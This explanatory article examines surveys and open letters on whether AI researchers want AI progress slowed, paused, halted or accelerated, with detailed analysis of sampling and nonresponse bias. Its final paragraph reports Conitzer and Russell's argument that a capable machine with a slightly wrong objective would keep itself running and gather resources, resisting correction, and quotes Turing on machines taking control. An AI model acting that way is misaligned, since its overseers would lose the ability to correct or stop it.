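# AI researchers' views on slowing, pausing or accelerating AI progress

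## What it means to slow, pause or halt AI, and whom the surveys ask

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast their field should advance. Several organisations have surveyed them about this, and since 2023 many researchers have also signed public letters on the subject, some of which demand that part of the work stop. Governments and journalists cite both kinds of evidence because researchers know the technology better than most people do. However, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warned in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents, though experts in AI research, might lack skill at forecasting or knowledge of the non-technical factors that also influence the field.

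An AI researcher is someone who does technical research in AI, but each survey team defines the group differently. The proposals to slow, pause or halt AI vary at least as much as the people surveyed, and treating four of these proposals as one causes a lot of confusion.

### Slowing, pausing, halting and preparing to slow

Slowing AI means continuing to develop it, but at a lower rate than now. Survey teams measure support for slowing with a pace question, which asks respondents to choose between slower progress, faster progress and the present speed. Progress could be slowed in different ways, such as longer testing before release, less funding or limits on chip sales.

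A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known request for one. Its signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and it takes enormous computing power for the largest models. Companies could still have sold their existing models, and work on smaller systems could have continued. Wired's headline, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, may have misled readers, because the signatories had not asked OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off.

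A halt has no set end. Its supporters usually name a condition for starting again, and a demanding enough condition makes the halt permanent in practice. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a halt of this kind, a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes people at nearly all mental work. According to the reference page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could go ahead safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, used the word "moratorium" when it covered the statement in its newsletter. People also use that word for the six-month pause proposed in 2023, so it can mean either a pause or a halt.

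A final option is to build the means to slow AI development later without slowing it now. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown of the most advanced AI development (Fortune, 2026). They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, had in mind public information about training and about the use of models inside the companies, followed by international agreements that each side can verify. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on his blog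 thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was one of the main reasons so many people could sign. Some coverage blurred this distinction, including Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which put "slowdown" in the headline and described momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism".

A respondent can support some of the four and oppose others. Marta, an invented example, studies medical imaging at a university. When a survey asks her what rate of AI progress would be best over the next five years, she picks "somewhat slower", because hospitals cannot test new tools as fast as they arrive. She would not have signed the pause letter of March 2023. She thinks six months is too short to set up any real oversight, and she expects that companies would stockpile chips during the pause and then make up the lost progress. She also opposes halting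 the most ambitious research until scientists can fully control its products, because she believes they will learn to control such systems only by building and studying them. But she does want governments to have a working method for slowing the leading companies, in case they need it.

A team that asked Marta only about pace would correctly count her among those who want restraint, while a team that asked only about a halt would correctly count her among the opponents.

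Real people also hold such mixed views. Dean Ball and Leo Gao, both of OpenAI, signed the same text, and Mowshowitz quoted both. Ball did not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown might be necessary but still wanted a plan for one, while Gao thought that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

### AGI, HLMI and frontier AI

The meaning of a slowdown or halt also depends on which work it covers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary and there is no agreed test for it. Two researchers who both oppose a halt to AGI research may therefore have different work in mind.

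AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, uses a stricter notion than AGI, called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. HLMI is stricter than AGI because machines must be able to do every task instead of most, and at a lower cost than human workers. People might still hold nearly every job after HLMI exists, if employers had not yet adopted it.

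Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. AGI and HLMI are levels of ability, but the frontier moves as systems improve, which makes a pause harder to draft. In March 2023, "more powerful than GPT-4" described a handful of unreleased systems; it would now cover many ordinary products.

Most AI research is not frontier research in this sense. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence noted in its Presidential Panel report (AAAI 2025) that the scale and cost of the leading models currently keep universities from developing them. Much of the field would therefore continue working if frontier research stopped.

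### Three groups that share a name

News reports use "AI researchers" for at least three groups of people.

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published peer-reviewed papers at selective venues. For its 2023 survey, it contacted people who had published in the previous year at one of five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They work in universities and companies, on subjects ranging from learning theory to robotics. Many are early in their careers, and the median respondent had spent five years in his or her main area. Few of them are likely to have trained a frontier model, since a small number of companies build most of these models.

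AAAI, a professional society that shares its name with a conference, surveyed its own community for its panel report and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% named a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students, and just over half lived in North America. The society predates the current AI boom, and its report discusses at length logic, planning and formal proof, methods that owe little to large language models. Respondents who have spent decades on those methods may feel less involved in the race between a few companies.

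Staff at frontier companies build the systems that a pause or a halt would stop. They see new models before the public does, so they know things the other groups don't. They are also paid by firms that have a great deal to lose from a slowdown. Not all of them are researchers. Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's LinkedIn headcounts from July 2026, which show 10,473 people at OpenAI, 10,219 at Google DeepMind and 5,567 at Anthropic. These counts include lawyers and salespeople, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" include a chief executive and a head of strategy as well as scientists.

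The groups overlap. A scientist at Google DeepMind may publish at NeurIPS and belong to AAAI, and AI Impacts collects names from the AAAI conference, among other places. AAAI also says researchers are steadily moving to companies, which have the hardware, so the balance between the groups shifts from one survey to the next.

### How survey results can mislead

A sampling frame is the list of people from which a survey draws its respondents. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of about 21,800 authors who had published at selected venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The frame excluded anyone who had not published at those venues that year, however eminent, including company scientists whose employers keep their work private. An open letter has no sampling frame, and nobody records who read it and decided not to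 sign.

After 1,607 of AI Impacts' messages bounced, 18,459 working addresses remained, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace compares this with 4% for a similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025). She also cites an analysis of 199 surveys of many kinds, in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

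A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer differ in their views from those who don't. This error is called nonresponse bias. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 want slower progress. If one in five of those 300 replies, but only one in ten of the other 700, the survey receives 60 answers in favour of slowing and 70 against. It will report 46% in favour when the true share is 30%. The overall response rate of 13% doesn't reveal the error, because the survey would have found the correct share if both groups had replied at that rate.

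AI Impacts tried to reduce bias from who chose to respond. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It sent reminders and paid each respondent $50, after a trial in which offering money clearly raised the number of replies. It also checked whether some groups were less likely to respond. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list, and women were about 66% as likely.

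A common concern is that people alarmed about AI were more likely to respond. Grace replies that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median probability of human extinction, or of a similar loss of power, as the whole sample. This is good evidence that such a bias didn't skew the risk estimates, but it doesn't rule out bias in the answers about pace, because the researchers most eager to respond might have had other reasons for doing so.

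Respondents can also skip questions they dislike. This was rare in the 2023 survey, where on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Most questions still have far fewer than 2,778 answers, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by showing each of them to a random part of the sample. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning, for example. The answers on each topic in the AAAI report therefore come from people interested enough to choose it, and may not represent the views of the other respondents.

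Wording can change results more than any of this. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report asking some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks. The team could not explain the gap. Perhaps the two words make people think of different things, or perhaps the questions about particular jobs, which came just before the one on all occupations, made respondents more cautious.

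Answers to questions about a "task" and an "occupation" can differ by 69 years, so "somewhat slower" and "stop until we have full control" should not be treated as measures of the same attitude. Questions about pace also ask respondents to compare their preferred speed with the current one, which is different in 2026 from what it was in October 2023. A researcher could change her answer from "current speed" to "slower" because the field has sped up, even if the pace she prefers has stayed the same.

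In order of date, the main surveys and letters are:

- 2016: AI Impacts' first Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with 352 respondents
- June to August 2022: its second survey, with 738 respondents
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's letter for a six-month pause
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, without a request for restrictions
- October 2023: AI Impacts' third survey, with 2,778 respondents
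- 2024: its fourth survey, the subject of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*
- March 2025: the AAAI panel report, with the society's survey of 475 people
- 2025: the survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute's statement for a prohibition on superintelligence
- July 2026: "Pacing the Frontier", by employees of frontier AI companies

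## The AI Impacts question on the best rate of progress

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers twice what rate of progress would be best, in October 2023 and in December 2024. Neither slower nor faster progress won a majority either time. Only a minority of the invited researchers replied, so both results could be off by chance or because those who didn't reply think differently.

### Who answered in October 2023, and how

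The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October, about seven months after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause, so respondents had had time to hear the arguments. Grace and colleagues describe an eventful year that included the launch of GPT-4, two widely signed letters on AI safety, and the beginnings of regulation in the US, the UK and the EU.

For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts invited authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and the number of participants rose almost fourfold to 2,778, or 15% of the people it reached. The wider list could have brought in people with different views, so Grace and colleagues compared authors from the original conferences with authors from the new venues and found that their opinions were similar.

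AI Impacts showed the pace question to a random subset of participants, so only about a quarter of them answered it. The team based the size of each question's subset on how important the question was and how much extra answers would help. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports 675 answers. Because the subset was random, the people who answered should resemble the rest of the respondents.

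AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally", and they chose from five answers. The margins in the table are in percentage points and cover the chance error in about 19 samples out of 20.

| Answer | Share | People (approximate) | Margin |
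|---|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 32 | ±1.6 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 202 | ±3.5 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 182 | ±3.3 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 154 | ±3.2 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 105 | ±2.7 |

In total, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower progress. The lead of 3.7 points amounts to about 25 people.

A different random draw of 675 people would have given a slightly different lead. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. For the gap between two answers to the same question, it is √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n], where a and b are the two shares and n is the number of answers. With a = 0.384, b = 0.347 and n = 675, the standard error is 3.3 points. The lead is only 1.1 times that, and statisticians usually look for a ratio of about two before they treat a difference as real. If equal numbers of researchers wanted faster and slower progress,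 samples of this size would still show a gap of at least 3.7 points, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The data are consistent with a true lead of anything from 10 points for faster progress to almost 3 points for slower progress.

The survey is good evidence that neither side had a majority among researchers like those who replied, but not that researchers prefer speeding up to slowing down. Even at the top of the margin of error, support reaches only about 38% for slower progress and about 42% for faster progress.

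More respondents chose "much faster" than "much slower", and the gap of 10.8 percentage points is more than six times its standard error, so chance can't explain it either. Respondents who wanted faster progress were far more likely to want a big change than those who wanted slower progress. But about 80% of all respondents chose either the current speed or one of the two answers next to it.

A writer can use this split to support opposite headlines by adding the middle group to either side, since about 62% of respondents did not want faster progress and about 65% did not want slower progress. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* wrongly presented the split as an undecided verdict on whether AI development needs a pause, which AI Impacts had not asked about. It also put support for slower and for faster progress at about 35% each,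 which is right for slower but about three points too low for faster.

### What respondents had to assume

AI Impacts' instruction that any change affects all projects equally removes a common objection to slowing down, that whoever slows will lose to rivals who don't. A researcher in California might want slower progress everywhere but think it reckless for American companies to slow down while Chinese companies carry on. She can answer "somewhat slower" under this instruction, but might have answered "current speed" or even "somewhat faster" if the question had been about American companies alone. The 34.7% can therefore include people who would oppose any slowdown by their own country or employer alone.

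The instruction also takes away one reason for speeding up, because no side can pull ahead if everyone speeds up equally. If they followed it, the 38.4% who chose a faster rate had other reasons, such as wanting the medical or economic benefits sooner. Some respondents probably ignored the instruction, since people often bring their ordinary worries to a hypothetical question, but nobody checked how many did.

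Under this instruction, all projects change speed together, so none of the five answers fits a researcher who wants the most powerful models to advance more slowly and safety research to advance more quickly. This is not an odd combination, given that 70% of those asked in the same survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Such a researcher might choose "somewhat slower" because she cares most about the powerful models, or "current speed" because she thinks the two effects cancel out.

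Respondents also had to imagine what would slow progress. Governments might require a licence for large training runs, investors might lose interest, or researchers might run short of good ideas. Someone could welcome a slowdown that happened by itself and still oppose any law that would cause one. Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts asked how much less progress the field would have made over the past decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding, training data or researchers' effort. On average, respondents thought the largest loss would have come from a slower fall in the cost of computing, although the number of extreme answers made Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question. AI Impacts did not ask which of these inputs anyone should restrict.

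"Current speed" is ambiguous because most respondents thought that progress was accelerating. In 2023, 60% of them said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 17% said the first half. If they were right, "current speed" could mean that each of the next five years brings roughly as much progress as 2023 did, which would be slower than the trend. It could also mean that the field keeps accelerating as before. Researchers who wanted to end the acceleration and researchers who wanted no interference could therefore both have chosen this answer. "Somewhat" is just as vague, since one respondent may have had a 10% change in mind and another may have imagined progress at half the speed.

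The answers are evidence of respondents' general attitude towards the speed of the field, setting aside the problem of rivals. They are much weaker evidence about support for any particular policy.

### The same question in December 2024

AI Impacts asked researchers about pace again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

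Portfolio reports that this time 34% wanted faster progress, 29% wanted the current speed and 34% wanted slower progress. The share that chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. The total for slower progress hardly changed, so the share that chose "somewhat slower" must have fallen from about 30% to about 25%.

These figures need some caution because the three main shares add up to only 97%. Rounding the shares to whole numbers can't explain the gap, since it changes the total by at most 1.5 points. Perhaps some respondents gave an answer outside the scale, or one of the shares is wrong. If all three missing points belonged to one side, that side would have 37% against the other's 34%.

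Portfolio also doesn't give the number of people who answered the pace question, which affects the size of the sampling error. In 2023, 24% of participants (675 people) answered it, and the same proportion of 1,580 gives a reasonable guess of about 384. The two surveys seem to have handled at least their extinction questions alike, since about 95% of participants answered one of the three versions in 2023 and 94% did in 2024. At most 1,580 people can have answered the pace question, so it is worth testing each change with both 384 and 1,580 answers.

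Support for slower progress fell from 34.7% to 34%, a change too small to be worth testing. Support for faster progress fell by 4.4 points. With 384 answers in the second survey, this fall is 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. If all 1,580 people had answered, it would be almost exactly two standard errors, which is borderline at best. The lead of faster over slower progress shrank from 3.7 points to zero, but this change is smaller than its standard error with either number of answers.

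The rise in "much slower" looks more solid. An increase from 4.8% to 9% is 2.5 standard errors with 384 responses and 3.8 with 1,580. Even if the 9% is really 8.5% rounded up, the increase would pass the usual significance test as long as at least about 270 people answered the question. However, the scale has five options, and one of them is quite likely to move a good deal by chance. A change of 2.5 standard errors would happen by chance about once in 80 tries for a single option chosen in advance, but up to about once in 16 for whichever of the five moved most. There was probably a real shift towards "much slower", but the evidence for it would be a good deal stronger with 1,580 responses than with 384.

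Some of the shift may come from a change in whose answers were counted, rather than from people changing their minds. For the second survey, AI Impacts drew up a new list, using authors from 2023 instead of 2022, and dropped almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had not meant to invite. Such changes can move a small share like 5% by a few points.

The rate of progress that respondents used as a baseline had also changed. In October 2023, their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI, meaning machines that outdo people at every task, by 2047. In December 2024, they gave the same chance by 2042. Yet the share who wanted slower progress stayed the same. Many respondents may have been content with the faster schedule, or they may have answered the pace question from a general feeling about technology, without connecting it to their forecasts. The published totals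 don't show which explanation is right, and the answers are now almost two years old.

### What the people who did not reply could change

The standard errors above cover only random sampling error. Chance decided which participants saw the pace question, but researchers chose whether to take part, and most didn't. When the 2023 results came out, a reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the survey, doubted that it was worth the roughly $138,000 paid to participants, given how large the nonresponse bias might be. The reader suggested that AI Impacts instead invite a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offer each a higher payment, such as $100.

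Grace and colleagues argue that 15% is a normal response rate for a large survey of experts, citing a survey of life scientists that reached 15.7%. They also list earlier surveys in their own field, including one in 2019 in which 524 of the 2,652 invited machine learning authors took part (20%), and a 2022 survey of computational linguists that reached 327 of a target population of 6,323 (5%). These comparisons suggest that AI Impacts got a response rate similar to those of other surveys, but they don't show that the bias is small, because all of these surveys could be biased.

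Of every 1,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited in December 2024, about 103 replied, and about 35 of those (34%) wanted slower progress. Without assumptions about the other 897, the share of all invited researchers who wanted slower progress could be anywhere from 3.5%, if none of the 897 did, to 93%, if all of them did. The same calculation for the 2023 survey, which had a higher response rate, gives a range of 5% to 90%. The ranges for faster progress are equally wide because their width depends only on the share of people who did not reply.

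The commenter's plan would narrow the range only slightly. If 35% of the 4,000 people replied, the payments would total about as much as in 2023, and the true share favoring slower progress could still be anywhere from 12% to 77%. The sample would be half as large, so the sampling error would grow. The plan would probably still be worthwhile, because nonresponse creates more uncertainty than sampling error. But at any response rate a survey of busy researchers is likely to reach, estimating the true share would still require some assumption about the people who don't reply.

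The ends of these ranges would require very strange behaviour. For the true share in 2024 to be 3.5%, every researcher who wanted slower progress must have replied, but only about 7% of the others. For it to be 93%, every researcher who did not want slower progress must have replied, but only 4% of those who did want it. Yet the invitation, at least in 2023, mentioned only a survey on the future of AI progress, and people ignore such messages for many unrelated reasons, such as a deadline or a full inbox. Researchers' opinions on pace may have had some influence on whether they replied, but can hardly have been the main reason.

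Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias by comparing groups' response rates and found that most groups replied at similar rates. The exceptions included women and authors with many citations, each roughly two-thirds as likely to take part as others on the list. By themselves, such gaps bias the results only slightly. For example, a group that makes up a fifth of the list but replies at two-thirds of the rate of everyone else would be 14% of the respondents. Even if support for slower progress were 20 points higher in this group than among the rest, the survey would understate total support by only about one point.

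These checks are limited because they compare people by public facts, such as citation counts. Two researchers with the same career and citation count can hold opposite views on the pace of AI progress, and AI Impacts cannot know the views of someone who never replied.

It is also unclear which direction a bias would take. People who are alarmed about AI may be keener to fill in a survey about its future. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that expert surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Some of that optimism is a feature of the profession, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to spend a career on it. It would mislead a reader who took AI researchers for neutral judges of their field, but it isn't an error in measuring what they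 think.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied by asking the commenter how large the bias might be in numbers. The 2023 figures allow a rough estimate. If researchers who wanted slower progress were only two-thirds as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 44% instead of 35%. That gap in response rates is about as large as those AI Impacts found for women and for highly cited authors. If everyone else was instead two-thirds as likely to reply as those who wanted slower progress, the true share would be 26%. A true majority for slower progress would require everyone else to have been almost twice as likely to reply. This is possible but seems unlikely, because the gap would be much larger than any AI Impacts reported between groups, and the invitation didn't mention slowing down. A much smaller bias could explain the narrow lead of faster over slower progress.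 Supporters of faster progress would only need to have been 11% more likely to reply than supporters of slower progress.

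## The AAAI survey on halting AGI research and on safety priorities

AI Impacts asked researchers about the speed of AI progress and found no majority on either side. AAAI asked its community about a much more drastic step, halting research aimed at AGI until people can fully control such systems. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed a halt. But 77% also thought it more important to design AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than to pursue AGI directly, so opposing a halt doesn't imply support for building AGI as fast as possible.

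### How AAAI ran its panel and survey

AAAI, which is based in the United States, had at least one other panel on the future of the field before 2025. According to AAAI, an earlier panel studied the possible long-term effects of AI on society, including the prospect of machines with human-level abilities, and gave a briefing at the IJCAI conference in 2009.

Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, the society's president from 2022 to 2025, set up the new panel. She picked 24 experienced researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly in monthly calls. They chose 17 topics and wrote a chapter on each, with help from 15 outside contributors. Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research contributed to the chapter on AGI. The report came out in March 2025. In December, AAAI released a filmed discussion of AGI among the report's authors, the first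 in a series.

Most of the panel came from universities. Four of its 25 members, including Rossi, listed a company affiliation (IBM, Microsoft and, in two cases, a part of Sony), and none listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Meredith Ellison, the society's executive director, told Naylor, which publishes for professional associations, that AI was back in the news and the moment seemed right to show how much research there is still to do. A society with that aim is unlikely to campaign for a halt, which is a reason to consider the panel's interpretation of the survey separately from the answers.

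The panel wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so AAAI staff prepared and sent out a survey on the same topics. Most of the 475 responses came from academics. North America had the most respondents, followed by Asia with 20% and Europe with 19%. AAAI's introduction to the report does not give the number of invitations, so the response rate is unknown.

Respondents chose their topics, so far fewer than 475 people answered the questions in each chapter. A little over 260 answered those on reasoning, and about 147 answered those on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body such as a robot. For two other chapters, the number of respondents can be worked out from the percentages. In the ethics and safety chapter, 49.38%, 58.75% and 71.88% match 79, 94 and 115 people out of 160, and nearly every other percentage fits 160 as well. The percentages in the chapter on AI agents fit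 167.

If the AGI questions drew a similar share of respondents to the four chapters above, about 150 to 260 people answered the halt question. A result of 70% would then have a margin of error between about 5.5 and 7.5 points either way, so it would still be a majority. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* both report another AGI result as a share of all 475 respondents. That would be right only if everyone had chosen the AGI questions, but at most slightly more than half of respondents chose the questions for any of the four chapters above.

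Self-selection is a bigger worry than chance. The panel warned about it in the chapter on embodied AI, where 74% of those who answered said the topic was at least somewhat relevant to their own research. The people who chose AGI were probably also more involved with that topic than other respondents. Some will have been working towards AGI and others worrying about it, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

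Only a strong bias could hide a majority for a halt. Even if everyone who did not oppose the halt supported it, support among respondents would be 30%. For the true share to be half, opponents would have to be 2.3 times as likely as supporters to answer the question. However, people selected themselves twice, by replying to the survey and then by picking AGI as a topic, so a ratio of about 1.5 at each step would be enough. This seems unlikely, but less so than a single ratio of 2.3.

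### What a "no" to the halt could mean

These are the main results on AGI:

| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Halting research aimed at AGI until people can fully control it | Opposed | 70% |
| Which goal should have priority | An acceptable balance of risk and benefit | 77% |
| | Pursuing AGI directly | 23% |
| AGI that private companies develop | Should be under public control | 82% |
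| Scaling up current approaches to reach AGI | Unlikely or very unlikely to work | 76% |

News reports differ on what condition would end the halt. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that a minority wants to stop AGI research until there are methods for fully controlling such systems. The Decoder describes a pause until safety mechanisms are in place, which sounds far less demanding. A company could install safety mechanisms such as filters and an emergency shutdown within months and still be a long way from full control. Respondents who rejected the demand for full control might well have accepted a pause with the less demanding condition.

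They could also have rejected it for several quite different reasons, which the 70% lumps together.

The simplest interpretation is that respondents want AGI research to continue. The panel read the answers this way. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, it described "a cautious yet forward-moving approach" and a preference for responsible development over "a race toward AGI". Other parts of the survey support this interpretation. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 47% called it essential for AI research to focus on human-level reasoning, and another 41.6% called it valuable. Human-level reasoning is a large part of what AGI means, so a halt could stop work that nearly nine in ten of them want. It would also affect much more university research than the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

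Respondents might also accept strict limits on AGI research but think full control is an impossible condition. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the ethics and safety chapter, list it as an open question whether anyone can formally verify (mathematically prove) that a system meets safety requirements, or whether this is hopeless with neural networks. They also call today's methods of alignment, or getting AI to do what people want, extremely brittle. In the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness, AAAI reports that around 60% of respondents did not expect either factuality or trustworthiness to be solved soon. A researcher who doubts that chatbots will soon stop making things up is unlikely to expect full control of AGI in the near future, so she would see the proposed halt as a ban.

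Doubts about enforcement are harder to find in the results. RTInsights wrote that the majority either did not support a halt or believed it would be unenforceable, but gave no figures to separate the two. A few respondents made a similar argument in the ethics and safety chapter, saying that regulation doesn't work because people ignore existing standards, but they were writing about AI ethics in general. The lack of an agreed test for AGI would also make a halt hard to enforce. An inspector could count the chips a company uses to train a model, but would struggle to decide whether a university project on planning is "aimed at AGI".

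Finally, respondents may think AGI too distant to be worth stopping. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about. In the AAAI survey, 76% did not expect scaling to produce AGI. Scaling means making existing kinds of models larger and training them with more data and computing power. According to RTInsights, 84% also thought that neural networks alone would not be enough. Of those who answered the questions on AI's public image, 79% said that people's perceptions of AI's abilities don't match reality. Rodney Brooks, who chaired the report's chapter on the subject, told Gizmodo that much of the public discussion accepts the hype as accurate. A researcher who agrees with Brooks could think that a halt would make the same mistake.

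Researchers who doubt that scaling will produce AGI may still think AGI is near, since another method could produce it. Over 60% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. A researcher with this view may have a fairly definite idea of how to build AGI but disagree with the large companies about the method. In the chapter on embodied AI, the panel saw no intrinsic obstacle so far to building robots that match or exceed human performance.

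Russell has doubts about scaling but is also seriously concerned about AGI. He told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4's release, and that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. In the report, he and Conitzer warn that machines more capable than people would very likely pursue the wrong objectives and that people would be unable to stop them.

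The doubts about scaling are also old by the standards of the field. The survey was complete by March 2025, and Live Science's reasons for pessimism at the time included that OpenAI had not yet released its rumoured GPT-5. OpenAI released it that August. This doesn't prove the 76% wrong, because companies have changed their training methods as well as adding scale, but respondents might give different answers now. Even at the time, panel members disagreed about how the public misjudges AI. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, including most AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that their impressions lag a year or two behind the technology.

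The panel's own summary supports only one of these explanations, the wish for research to continue. The answers on trustworthiness and the chairs' open questions give good indirect support to another, the belief that full control is too high a bar. The other two have weaker support: a few general comments and a remark in the press for doubts about enforcement, and answers that were mostly about methods for the view that AGI is far off.

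### Opposing a halt while putting safety first

If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them both opposed a halt and gave priority to an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, because the shares who took each position (70% and 77%) add up to 147%. The 23% who preferred to pursue AGI directly can account for at most a third of the opposition to a halt.

It is consistent to prioritize safety and oppose a halt to AGI research, because setting a priority for researchers doesn't require forbidding other work. A cancer researcher can think that safer treatments matter more than stronger ones without wanting to close every laboratory that works on stronger ones.

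The two questions also set different standards of safety. An acceptable balance of risk and benefit allows some risk if the benefits are large enough, but a requirement of full control does not. Regulators approve a medicine when its benefits outweigh its side effects, and few people would want them to wait for one with no side effects. A respondent who thinks about AI this way would choose the balance of risk and benefit and reject the halt for the same reason.

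However, the 77% may include people who are not worried about safety. Respondents had to weigh one goal against another, and someone who considers AGI a fantasy or a dull research goal could choose the alternative for that reason alone. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, van der Weij pointed out that the split shows researchers are far from agreed on AGI as the main goal of their field. That is a safer conclusion than saying that 77% put safety above everything else.

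The answers on public control are better evidence that opponents of a halt wanted some restrictions. By the same arithmetic, at least 52% of respondents opposed a halt and also wanted AGI under public control if a private company develops it. These views are consistent, since public control only matters if AGI is built. But "publicly controlled", The Decoder's phrase, covers a wide range of policies. A government could own the system, or it could leave the system with the company and decide who may use it and for what. Many researchers would support one of these policies and oppose the other, so the 82% support for public control is weak evidence that respondents favored either.

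### What respondents and panel wrote about ethics and safety

Of the roughly 160 people who answered the ethics and safety chapter's questions, 75% named misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges, 58.75% named privacy and 49.38% named responsibility, including the question of whom to blame when a system built from many suppliers' parts does harm. AI already causes all three problems, and halting AGI research would leave existing systems in use, so respondents who were thinking mainly of these harms had little reason to see a halt as the safe choice.

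Asked how to tackle AI safety, 74.38% of respondents chose education, 71.88% technical research and 60.62% regulation, while 85.5% stressed work across several disciplines. A majority also thought AI ethics research lacks sufficient resources. One participant complained that students graduate and then do exactly the opposite of what the world needs. Others wanted legal accountability and enforceable safety standards, although some considered AI ethics too vague and too open to political influence to achieve much.

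The 60% who supported regulation and the 70% who opposed a halt were probably not identical groups, but the two positions are compatible because most regulation applies to products and their use. Respondents seem to have worried about deployment in particular. In the chapter on evaluation, 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems is impeding research, but only 58% expected organisations to hold back from deploying AI until better methods exist. AAAI took the gap as a sign of concern that companies are rushing applications into use without suitable checks. Stricter testing before release would address that concern without requiring anyone to stop research.

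Conitzer and Russell give much more space to the long-term danger than the respondents' top three concerns would suggest. They begin with the difficulty of specifying an objective correctly, which they call the King Midas problem, after the king who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. They argue that a very capable machine would pursue its objective even if that objective were slightly wrong. It would also have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any objective, and this would make it harder to correct. They quote Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

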